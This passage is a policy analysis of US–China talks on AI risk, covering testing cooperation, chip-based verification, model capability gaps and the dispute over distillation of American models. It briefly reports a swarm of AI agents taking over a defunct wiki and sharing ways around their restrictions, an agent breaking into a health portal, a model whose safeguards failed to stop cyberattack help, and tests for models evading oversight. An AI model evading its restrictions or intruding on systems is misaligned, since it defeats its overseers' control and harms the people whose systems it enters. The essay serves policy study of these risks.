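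Experts disagree about whether testing is a good place to start. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argues that it is. He says the two sides could discuss how to organise red teams, as long as they do not share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology or explain how they prompt models to reveal sensitive data. Bucknall and colleagues think evaluation is a harder area for cooperation than shared protocols or research on verification. The two views are closer than they seem, because most of what Singer would share is protocol, meaning agreed procedures, and he would withhold much of what makes evaluation risky.

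Tests for loss of control may be the best serious subject. *Topics for Track IIs*, a paper by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests that experts could share technical details of tests for abilities that would help a misaligned model evade oversight. Neither government wants its own models to deceive it, so neither has much reason to use such a test as a training target. Sharing them still requires some caution, because a test of whether a model can copy itself to new computers would obviously be useful to hackers.

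China also has more to contribute than it did at Geneva in 2024. Singer reports that the Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the results resembled his company's. If two groups of testers reach similar results separately, they can compare their work as equals.

### How much the two countries already agree

Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues (2025) looked for subjects on which the two countries' own documents agreed. The Oxford Martin School published their report, *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, on 20 January 2025. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a conference version from that June, explains the method. In April 2024 the researchers gathered 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations,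 technical standards and papers by AI companies. They read them line by line in the original languages, sorted 430 passages by the risk or policy each one discussed, and graded the agreement on each subject.

| Agreement | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users knowing too little about a system; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting outside groups |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; decisions nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Testing models; simulated attacks; outside audits; licensing or registration; labelling AI-made content |
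| Weak | Loss of privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data and computing power; legal liability; trial schemes |

The two risks on which there was strong agreement mostly concern the quality of ordinary products. On dangerous capabilities and testing, which matter more to the dialogue, the two countries used similar words but often tested for different things. One Chinese benchmark grouped hazardous chemicals with gambling and pornography as content that a model should not produce. Under American policy, the test was whether a model made it easier to build a weapon than it would be with the internet alone. A model that refused a direct question about a nerve agent but helped with each innocent-looking step toward making one could pass the Chinese test and fail the American one.

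Siddiqui and colleagues recommended that the governments discuss dangerous capabilities and how to keep advanced models from non-state actors. They wanted to leave reliability to commercial standards bodies, tracing AI-made content to industry groups, and newer ideas to unofficial talks.

The American half of the evidence is dated. Nine executive branch documents supplied 161 of the 189 American passages. The report draws especially heavily on Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked in the month the report came out. Still, the report's main recommendation is close to what Bessent proposed in May 2026, so some of the common ground seems to remain despite the change of president.

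Officials may not be able to act on agreement on paper. To test this, Kimmel polled seven former American officials who had taken part in government talks with China, and six people from unofficial talks or AI safety work. They rated twelve topics from 1 to 5, with one score for importance and another for feasibility, meaning the chance that official talks would make real progress. Some of the topics came from the work of Siddiqui and colleagues.

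Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials gave it a better than even chance only on nuclear risk and the repair of open-source software. When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, the leading topics were weapons threats that AI could make worse, biosecurity controls on models, non-state actors and nuclear risk. Kimmel suggests starting with a working group that shares simple information and moving to closer cooperation only if that goes well.

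The poll is best read as the considered opinion of a few experienced people. Kimmel found them through professional contacts and referrals, and none were Chinese officials. Only seven were former officials, so if one of them changed a score from 2 to 4, the group's average would rise by almost 0.3, which could move a borderline topic past the halfway mark. The gap between the two groups is more convincing, because it appeared on nearly every topic.

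### Parallel national rules

Governments can adopt similar rules without trusting each other, because each has its own reasons to protect its citizens, and they may not need to negotiate. Biden's 2023 order required developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. China's draft export controls of October 2026 use the same figure as one of their tests for a frontier model. If Trump had kept the order, the two countries might now be using the same threshold for different purposes.

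China's domestic AI rules are binding, while the American ones are mostly voluntary. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues that the US president's order on model testing at least gives American officials something to bring to the talks. Kyle Chan has suggested that the two countries draw up nonbinding safety guidelines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*. Trump could probably accept those, since they would leave every decision to Washington.

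The weakness of parallel rules is that neither government can verify how the other enforces them. American officials cannot see whether a Chinese regulator quietly excuses a favoured company, nor can Chinese officials check American companies that test themselves. Each government may then hesitate to be strict for fear that the other is lenient. A new president can also cancel the American half of the arrangement in a day.

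### The 2015 promise on hacking

A declared promise is harder to abandon quietly, because the other government will notice and complain. But complaining may achieve little, as the United States found with the promise about trade secrets made during Xi's state visit in September 2015. That promise covered only hacking for commercial advantage that a government might "conduct or knowingly support", so each country could still spy for national security.

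The promise may at first have reinforced a decline in hacking from China that had other causes. In June 2016 the American security company FireEye reported a sharp fall in successful break-ins by groups it believed to be based in China. The fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and shortly before Xi's visit it threatened sanctions. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and bringing their hackers under tighter control.

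The promise did not last. In December 2018 the US Justice Department charged two Chinese men, whom it linked to China's Ministry of State Security, over a long hacking campaign against technology companies. American officials said the campaign broke the promise, while China denied stealing trade secrets.

The wording made such disputes almost inevitable. The designs for a jet engine are useful to both an air force and an airliner manufacturer, so stealing them could be permitted or forbidden spying depending on the thief's purpose. Washington could sometimes identify the hackers, but it could hardly prove their purpose to a government that did not want to be convinced. A government could also claim that it had not "knowingly" supported them.

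An AI promise would fail in the same way if it depended on intent. Neither side could tell whether the other had kept a promise not to develop AI "for the purpose of" military dominance. A promise to publish a summary of safety tests before releasing any frontier model would be much easier to judge, because everyone could see whether the summary had appeared, though it might be incomplete or untrue.

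The two governments would also need to agree on what their terms mean, as they did in 2015 for "trade secret." Kimmel notes that when Xi called for "secure and controllable" AI in July, he could have meant protecting users or protecting Chinese technology from foreign threats.

### Limits that each side can check

Verification means checking that another party is keeping a promise. Most proposals for verifying AI agreements focus on the specialised chips that train frontier models, because chips are physical objects and large numbers of them use a lot of electricity. Brookings reports that Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, has proposed safety agreements that would constrain China's AI development and put "modest constraints" on American AI. If these limits applied to training, each country would need to know roughly how many chips the other had, where they were and how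 it was using them.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into three problems. Inspectors have to make sure that nobody uses monitored chips to break the agreement, that newly made chips go to monitored sites, and that nobody has hidden older chips elsewhere.

Tracking new chips is feasible because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of the most advanced ones, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and track it to a data centre. Monitoring the known data centres is also feasible in principle, because inspectors can have the power shut off as a last resort.

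Hidden chips are much harder. The research group Epoch AI used public records and satellite images to identify the buildings that house about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It looked only for large sites, and governments with spies could find more. But Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites may miss data centres that use less than about 10 megawatts, which is enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million chips to China but can't identify their owners. If those chips were all about as powerful as H100s, 112 data centres of that size could hold them. This is why *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres.

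Once inspectors have found a data centre, they need to know what its chips are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 tools for monitoring and controlling chips by how close they were to practical use. The table gives the ratings for some of the most relevant tools.

| What inspectors want to know | Tool | Readiness in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a site matches its owner's description | Visits by inspectors | Usable now |
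| Whether chips are training a model | Records of power use and network traffic | Usable now if the owner cooperates |
| Where a chip is | Timing its replies to trusted computers | Needs engineering work |
| How much computing a training run used | Tamper-resistant counters in the chips | Needs research |
| Whether the owner's account of a training run is true | Rerunning parts of the training | Needs research |

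A chip's response time limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a computer in Shanghai sends a chip a question and gets a reply two milliseconds later, the chip cannot be more than 300 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that such a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

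To let inspectors check a training run, the developer would save copies of the model at intervals and record the data used between them. Inspectors could pick a few intervals at random, repeat the training and see whether the result matches the next saved copy. Researchers have described procedures for this, but nobody yet has one that is both efficient and provably secure at the scale of a frontier model.

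Even the tools that are ready have gaps. In one set of experiments, software recognised AI training from power, network and chip-use data with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against an owner who is trying to disguise the work. Developers are also getting better at spreading training across distant sites, which makes it easier to cheat by using many small buildings. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections, though these are far smaller than frontier models.

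The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) shows how intrusive a thorough system would be. Under it, countries would accept continuous on-site checks of how declared data centres used their chips. If inspectors could not be confident that the chips were doing nothing forbidden, the owner would have to switch them off.

Checking also has to be fast enough to leave time for a response. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier development between a leading country and one six months behind. Both stop improving their models but keep buying chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. After two years, a country that cheats can use 16 times as much computing power as at the start, which in Gan's model makes its research four times as fast. The weaker country would have needed 12 months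 to catch up at the start of the pause, but now needs only 5.7. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the stronger country has to discover cheating and respond.

In Gan's main example, the pause stops being worthwhile after about 19 months, because deterring cheating would cost more than the countries gain from cooperating. The pause could last almost 32 months if monitoring cost half as much, but the countries would have no reason to begin if it cost twice as much. These figures come from an invented scenario, so they don't predict how long a real pause would last. But the mechanism is plausible, and it implies that an agreement to stop training larger models would last longer if it also limited the stock of chips.

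### Why the talks leave verification out

The most basic reason is that neither government has accepted a limit that the other would need to check. They can exchange views without inspectors, and even the agreed incident channel relies on each side to volunteer information.

Neither country much wants to change this. Trump is reluctant to open up American AI because of the US lead, which he put at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" in September, CBS News reported. China is reluctant because it is behind, and Kimmel thinks Beijing may see proposals for limits as a covert way to contain it. He compares this to nuclear weapons, where China appears to be racing for parity with the United States instead of negotiating from a weaker position.

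Inspections could also reveal secrets. Bucknall and colleagues warn that an inspector who visits a data centre to count chips could learn about its hardware and how to get past its security. Gan notes that arms control is rare partly because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger a country. His model includes only the financial cost of monitoring, not this risk, so it probably makes agreement look easier than it would be.

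Counting chips would be especially awkward for these two governments. If China declared all its chips, Washington would learn how well its export controls were working and might discover smuggled chips. China would be unlikely to do this while the United States refused to discuss those controls. Singer argues that Washington should reject any deal that trades chips for safety promises, which would rule out one obvious way to persuade Beijing. Siddiqui and colleagues had already found only weak agreement on limiting computing power and on disclosure, both of which chip-based verification would need.

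Bucknall and colleagues consider verification research one of the easier areas for rivals to work on together, because a method for measuring how much computing a training run used does little to improve anyone's models. They see a risk that one side would hide a way to cheat in the tools, so they suggest developing them in public and paying people who find flaws. Inspectors could also agree in advance on what their instruments may record. The Open Skies Treaty did this for surveillance flights by allowing only approved sensors with a fixed resolution.

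The work would have to start long before anyone needed the results. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure counters, and that another four years would pass before enough of the new chips were in use. If the companies began now, the counters would become widespread sometime between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034. Engineers would have little time to spare even under Plan A, a scenario by the American forecasting group AI Futures Project in which the two countries reach an agreement in 2029 and pause frontier development in 2035.

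## The arguments for and against talking

The case for the dialogue rests on four premises: some dangers from AI cross borders; neither country can prevent them alone; when something goes wrong, each government may misread the other's actions and make matters worse; and talking makes such mistakes less likely, with drawbacks both governments can accept. Supporters rarely state all four together. Xiao comes closest to arguing for all of them.

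If each of the four premises had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only 41%. That would be a weak basis for a treaty limiting computing power, but officials need much less confidence to justify a meeting.

### The case for the dialogue

AI agents have crossed borders this year. Besides the break-in at Australia's health portal, a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a defunct German software wiki in the spring and posted about 18,000 times, sharing ways around their restrictions. Imran Khalid, who describes the episode in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026), favours cooperation but points out that no Chinese model, laboratory or engineer was involved in it or in the attack on Hugging Face. A sceptic could conclude that the United States has a problem with its own companies and that China has little to do with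 it. The reply is that an agent able to get into an Australian government website could get into a Chinese one. That is a reasonable forecast, but no publicly known accident of this kind has yet crossed between the two countries.

The same facts count against the second premise. If American agents cause the accidents, Washington could prevent most of them by regulating American companies, without asking Beijing for anything. This objection is good for now but will weaken as Chinese models gain the same abilities. In July, British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study of Kimi K3, Moonshot's strongest model. The model's safeguards did not stop it from helping with cyberattacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

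On the third premise, Xiao warns that a government with little time and little trust could easily mistake another country's technical failure for a deliberate attack. Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, that there are still few concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or escalate a war. He wants experts to develop them, but the shortage also gives sceptics a reason to doubt the danger. Some evidence suggests that suspicion already shapes how people interpret technical faults. Xiao reports that China's national database of software flaws identified what it called a "backdoor" in Anthropic's Claude, after which Alibaba banned its staff from using the model. The word implies that somebody deliberately built a hidden way into the system.

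Beijing has left hotlines unanswered when angry, which counts against the fourth premise, but talks can be useful before any crisis. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the "low-hanging fruit" was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Chris McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, is less hopeful. He thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship allows, though he agrees that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

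In July, former American officials made the more self-interested case that even dialogue for its own sake would serve American security, Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Jeannette Chu, who was the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said talks show Americans where China is going with AI and what has succeeded or failed. Without them, she said, the United States would be less able to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". This may be the best argument for persuading American sceptics, but it would also confirm Chinese sceptics' suspicion that Washington wants the talks for spying.

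### How far behind Chinese models are

Several of the arguments depend on how close Chinese models are to American ones. Most measurements put them about half a year behind.

| Who measured | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability of the best Chinese and American models since 2023 | Seven months behind on average, with a range of four to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, April 2026 | About eight months behind |
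| CAISI | Hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 | Similar to an American model released in February |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Open-weight models and the frontier, 2026 | Four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025 |

A more recent estimate from 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice and produces a podcast about AI, puts the lag at six and a half months across dozens of tests (*China's AI runs on American chips*). *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a forecast that the gap could grow to nine months because of export controls, weak Chinese chips and American efforts to stop distillation.

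Other accounts describe China as almost level with the United States. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. Stanford University's AI Index found a gap of 2.7% in March, using a ranking in which people vote for the better of two models' answers. The top American model scored 1,503 points and the top Chinese model 1,464, according to Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026).

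The percentage means little. On the usual scale for such rankings, a lead of 39 points means that people prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. If the organisers added 1,000 points to every score, that rate would stay the same, but the gap would shrink to 1.6%.

Easy tests can also hide a gap between models. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg Businessweek report, describes a trial in which seven Chinese and American models each built an online coffee shop. Most of the sites worked perfectly. The job cost $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5, so a small business would reasonably choose the Chinese model.

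The gap was large on the much harder tasks that worry governments. In the joint British and American study, the models tried to turn 41 known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. The leading American models averaged 76.2% and gained full control in 20 cases. Kimi K3 averaged 32.2% and never gained full control. However, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of a separate simulated attack on a company's network in one of ten attempts.

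The difference in ability between American and Chinese models can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts Kimi K3 about six months behind but notes that "the months are denser now", because models improve more in each of them. A government worried about its lead should look at this difference in ability, while one worried about accidents should care more about when a Chinese model will be able to do what the dangerous American ones can do today, which is still about half a year away.

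### The distillation dispute

American officials say Chinese companies have kept up partly by distilling American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. Anthropic said in February that Chinese laboratories had held 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare. Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, which might be too few to look suspicious. In April, the White House accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

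On 8 September, less than two weeks before the first AI talks in New York, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency repeated the charge in a joint advisory. This time they named six companies. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* summarises the allegations:

| Company | What it allegedly extracted, and from which models | When |
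|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Capabilities of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok | Since late 2024 |
| Moonshot | Millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT | From mid-2025 |
| Alibaba | Capabilities of Claude and GPT-5 | Late 2025 |
| MiniMax | Models' written reasoning and data for training | No date reported |
| StepFun | Reasoning and coding ability | Late 2025 to early 2026 |
| Z.ai | Billions of words and word fragments from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus | By mid-2026 |

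The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. They said the companies hid behind false accounts and resellers that disguise where a request comes from. On Beijing's role, they said only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". Awareness does not necessarily mean that Beijing ordered the campaigns, which matters for the argument about trust.

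The Chinese commerce ministry replied the next day in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), saying the charges had no factual or legal basis. It called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said American companies had distilled Chinese models extensively. It accused Washington of double standards and of using security agencies to protect a monopoly. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, but also said China was willing to discuss AI with the United States as an equal.

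Chinese officials have not answered the specific allegations. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* notes that the foreign ministry did not dispute the claims about each company or the account of how they disguised their requests. In July the commerce ministry had offered one specific defence, that Chinese models came out too soon after American ones to have been distilled from them (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026)). This might clear a company of copying the newest American model, but the advisory describes campaigns going back almost two years.

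The charge of double standards has some merit. Distillation is not clearly illegal, and American AI companies face lawsuits over material they trained on without permission. However, anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model, whereas the Chinese companies allegedly used fake accounts to get around access limits. Washington has a stronger case against the alleged deception than against distillation itself.

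It is harder to establish how much distillation helps. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the United States' roughly sixteenfold advantage in computing power should give it a lead of about 13 months. Heffernan reports that the institute thinks distillation lets Chinese companies close roughly half of that gap. If so, American companies could double their lead by stopping it. Mowshowitz thinks distillation clearly helped Kimi K3 but explains far less than all of its ability.

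### American objections

Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, raised two of the main American objections in May. He told Semafor that he was "not sure that China is a trustworthy partner" and that a dialogue would probably involve theft of intellectual property.

Other senators disagreed, but not along party lines. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, supported talks because he wanted "some kind of international agreement" on the limits of AI and thought China faced many of the same threats. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat who used to work at the State Department, thought the two most powerful countries needed "some baseline relationship". He did not oppose the dialogue but wanted to see the details first.

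Blumenthal's point about trust applies mainly to promises. If Beijing promised to test its models and then did not, Washington would be worse off for having relied on the promise. So far, the dialogue has required Washington to rely on Beijing very little. An American official who doubts what a Chinese official says about a model's risks can still learn from it, and can test many Chinese models independently because their weights are public.

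In *Xi Comes to Washington*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Harding (2026) accepts that the governments might discuss AI safety. But he doubts that guardrails nobody can enforce or verify would restrain China, and he wants Washington to judge summits by what Beijing does afterwards. That is sensible advice for officials who might take a friendly meeting as proof of progress. His argument supports caution about what the meetings achieve, but it does not show that holding them does harm.

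The risk of theft depends on what officials share, and they can withhold the most sensitive testing techniques. The distillation dispute also suggests that diplomacy is a minor route for theft. If the advisory is right, Chinese companies took what they wanted through ordinary customer accounts, mostly before the dialogue existed, and refusing to meet He Lifeng would not have stopped them.

The last American objection is that talks give more time to the side that is behind. Liu thinks time is one of the main things Xi wants from calmer relations. Harding quotes analysts who believe the United States has only 24 to 36 months to prepare for a Chinese AI industry that is no longer short of computing power. If they are right, China's biggest weakness, its shortage of computing power, is temporary, and a few quiet years would benefit Beijing.

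But a quiet period helps China catch up only if it leads the United States to slow down or relax its controls. American companies have not slowed down because of the talks, and Bessent said in November that the understanding on military AI would not affect the competition, according to The Straits Times. The best public evidence that good relations can weaken controls also comes from November, when Trump suggested that his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have delayed restrictions on an important Nvidia customer to avoid a "blow up" with China (Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*). The customer was Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. But this evidence concerns relations as a whole, and Lutnick might have hesitated even if the presidents had never agreed to discuss AI.

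### The chip restrictions of 16 November

The administration soon tightened its controls anyway. The United States already banned sales of its most advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could rent them in a data centre in a country such as Malaysia and train a model over the internet. The Commerce Department restricted such rentals on 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia and three days before he met Xi.

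Under the new rule, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will give companies based in China, Russia or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* puts the limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts it at about 330 chips, presumably of a newer and faster model. The limit is far below what a company needs to train a frontier model. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Suppliers also need licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, except for some shipments to American companies.

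Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule "economic coercion" and said it went against the two countries' common understanding. He did not say which understanding he meant, and neither government's published account of the September summit includes a promise about chips. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule as a way to close loopholes.

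The Commerce Department said that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule. Bessent's Treasury was therefore restricting Chinese companies' access to computing power while leading the AI talks with China. This would reassure many Americans that he had not traded chips for safety promises, but a Chinese official could see it as proof that Washington wanted cooperation only on its own terms.

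The timing may have had little to do with the talks. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to run Megaspeed. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, thought this controversy had led the administration to act.

### Chinese objections

Chinese critics suspect that talk of safety is a cover for containment, an effort to hold back China's rise. Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong province, made this charge before the September summit in an article summarised by Asia Times. Chen thinks Washington is using the talks to push global rules that would keep other countries permanently at a disadvantage. Chen expected a few "toothless" clauses on risk and no concessions on technology, and predicted that containment would become more obvious after the American congressional elections in early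 November.

American policy seems to have been fairly consistent before and after the vote. The chip rule appeared about two weeks after the vote, which fits the prediction, but the prediction doesn't explain why the administration also tightened chip controls on 31 May, before the elections and only two weeks after the Beijing summit. According to GMA News, the Commerce Department said then that companies based in China needed licences for advanced chips even at their offices abroad.

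One reply to Chen is that Washington does not need a cover for its efforts to hold China back. It has openly restricted China's access to chipmaking machines since 2019 and to advanced Nvidia chips since 2022. In November Bessent said that the American companies' lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. But while Washington is making those efforts, it should expect China to examine its safety proposals closely.

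AI Safety in China reports that Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai supports cooperation on three conditions. Cooperation should be reciprocal, so that China is not "folded passively" into rules the United States has defined alone. It should cover a limited set of serious risks, without becoming a reason to treat civilian AI, open models or scientific exchange as security threats. It should include developing countries. A promise to warn each other about runaway agents would meet the first two conditions, since it would bind both governments equally. A ban on publishing the weights of advanced models would probably not meet the first, because it would fall mostly on Chinese companies.

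The other Chinese complaint is that Washington asks for openness while it tightens controls. Xiao makes a mild version of this complaint, writing that the United States wants to discuss shared risks but increasingly treats China's progress as a threat. She advises both governments to avoid new sanctions just before a dialogue. She also criticises Beijing for asking for serious technical talks without publishing an agenda, which has let Americans largely set the terms. Chinese officials could weaken the complaint by saying what information they want from Washington in return.

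Most of the Chinese experts in the May collection wanted talks. Sun Chenghao proposed extending the 2024 promise on nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia, and working out how to implement it. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential Beijing think tank, argued that only China and the United States could bring the world towards an effective system. These views are not official policy. Concordia AI, which collected them, works to connect Chinese and Western specialists, so it may have found more supporters of talks than a broader search would have.

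### What the two governments did while they talked

The record since May shows how each government behaved while agreeing to cooperate. The table draws on China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) for June and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) for August.

| 2026 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| June | Expands its list of "Chinese military companies" | Stops exports of goods with military uses to ten American entities and takes measures against 46 companies in government purchasing |
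| By early August | Bans imports of Chinese drones and adds 43 companies to a list of those it accuses of using forced labour | Controls drone exports to the United States and bans dealings with six American entities |
| September | Accuses six companies of distillation | Threatens countermeasures |
| November | Restricts the renting of chips abroad | Threatens "necessary measures" |

In each case, China presented its move as a response to an American one. This supports the Chinese complaint about American pressure. It is little evidence for or against Blumenthal's claim that China would break its word, because neither government's account of the AI agreement includes a promise to stop imposing restrictions.

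Harding has better evidence on broken promises, though it comes from trade. In early September he wrote that China had been slow to buy the American soybeans it promised in May, and that there was growing evidence it was not meeting its commitments. The 2015 promise on hacking also ended badly. Both cases are good reasons to want ways to check any serious promise on AI. The AI agreement is too new and vague to add much evidence.

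The New York and Shenzhen meetings both went ahead even though Washington ignored Xiao's advice before each, which is encouraging for supporters of talks. Presidents and ministers can meet politely while their governments punish each other's companies, but the scientists who would compare safety tests may find this harder. Xiao says some already worry that joining such exchanges could make travel or academic work difficult later.

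The American agencies recommended that AI companies subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers without telling them, which could make joint testing harder too. Companies would inform legitimate researchers, but a Chinese scientist testing an American model might still wonder whether its answers were genuine.

### Facts, values and strategy

Better evidence could settle some of these disagreements. Others would remain even if both countries accepted the same facts.

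| Disagreement | Kind | What might settle it |
|---|---|---|
| How far behind Chinese models are | Fact | Regular tests on hard tasks |
| How much distillation helps Chinese companies | Fact | Whether they fall further behind after American companies block it |
| Whether talks delay export controls | Fact | Records of why officials delayed or imposed them |
| Whether a government would mistake an accident for an attack | Forecast | Joint exercises, or a real accident |
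| How much risk of theft is worth accepting for a better warning | Value | No measurement |
| How large a lead the United States needs | Value and strategy | No measurement |
| How much say developing countries should have | Value | No measurement |

The size of the American lead does not settle whether the two countries should talk. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) describes how quickly China is catching up as the biggest disagreement in AI security. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, said in June that the lead was only six to nine months, and according to 80,000 Hours he used a similar figure to argue that "every month counts". Yet McGuire accepts that China is close and still sees some value in talking. A small lead is a reason to hurry if the main danger is losing a race, but a reason to talk soon if the main danger is an accident, because both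 countries will have dangerous models at almost the same time.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, a research scholar at the think tank GovAI, makes a similar point about proposals to slow AI down. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead the United States would need to slow down safely, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian concluded from American policy that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better".

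This attitude would make cooperation difficult however large the US lead was. Someone who wants the largest possible lead will always see a drawback in anything that helps China, including advice that makes Chinese models safer and therefore easier to sell, while someone who mainly fears accidents will often see the same advice as a benefit. If the lead does grow to nine months, observers will be able to see whether the people who now call it too small to risk cooperation change their minds.
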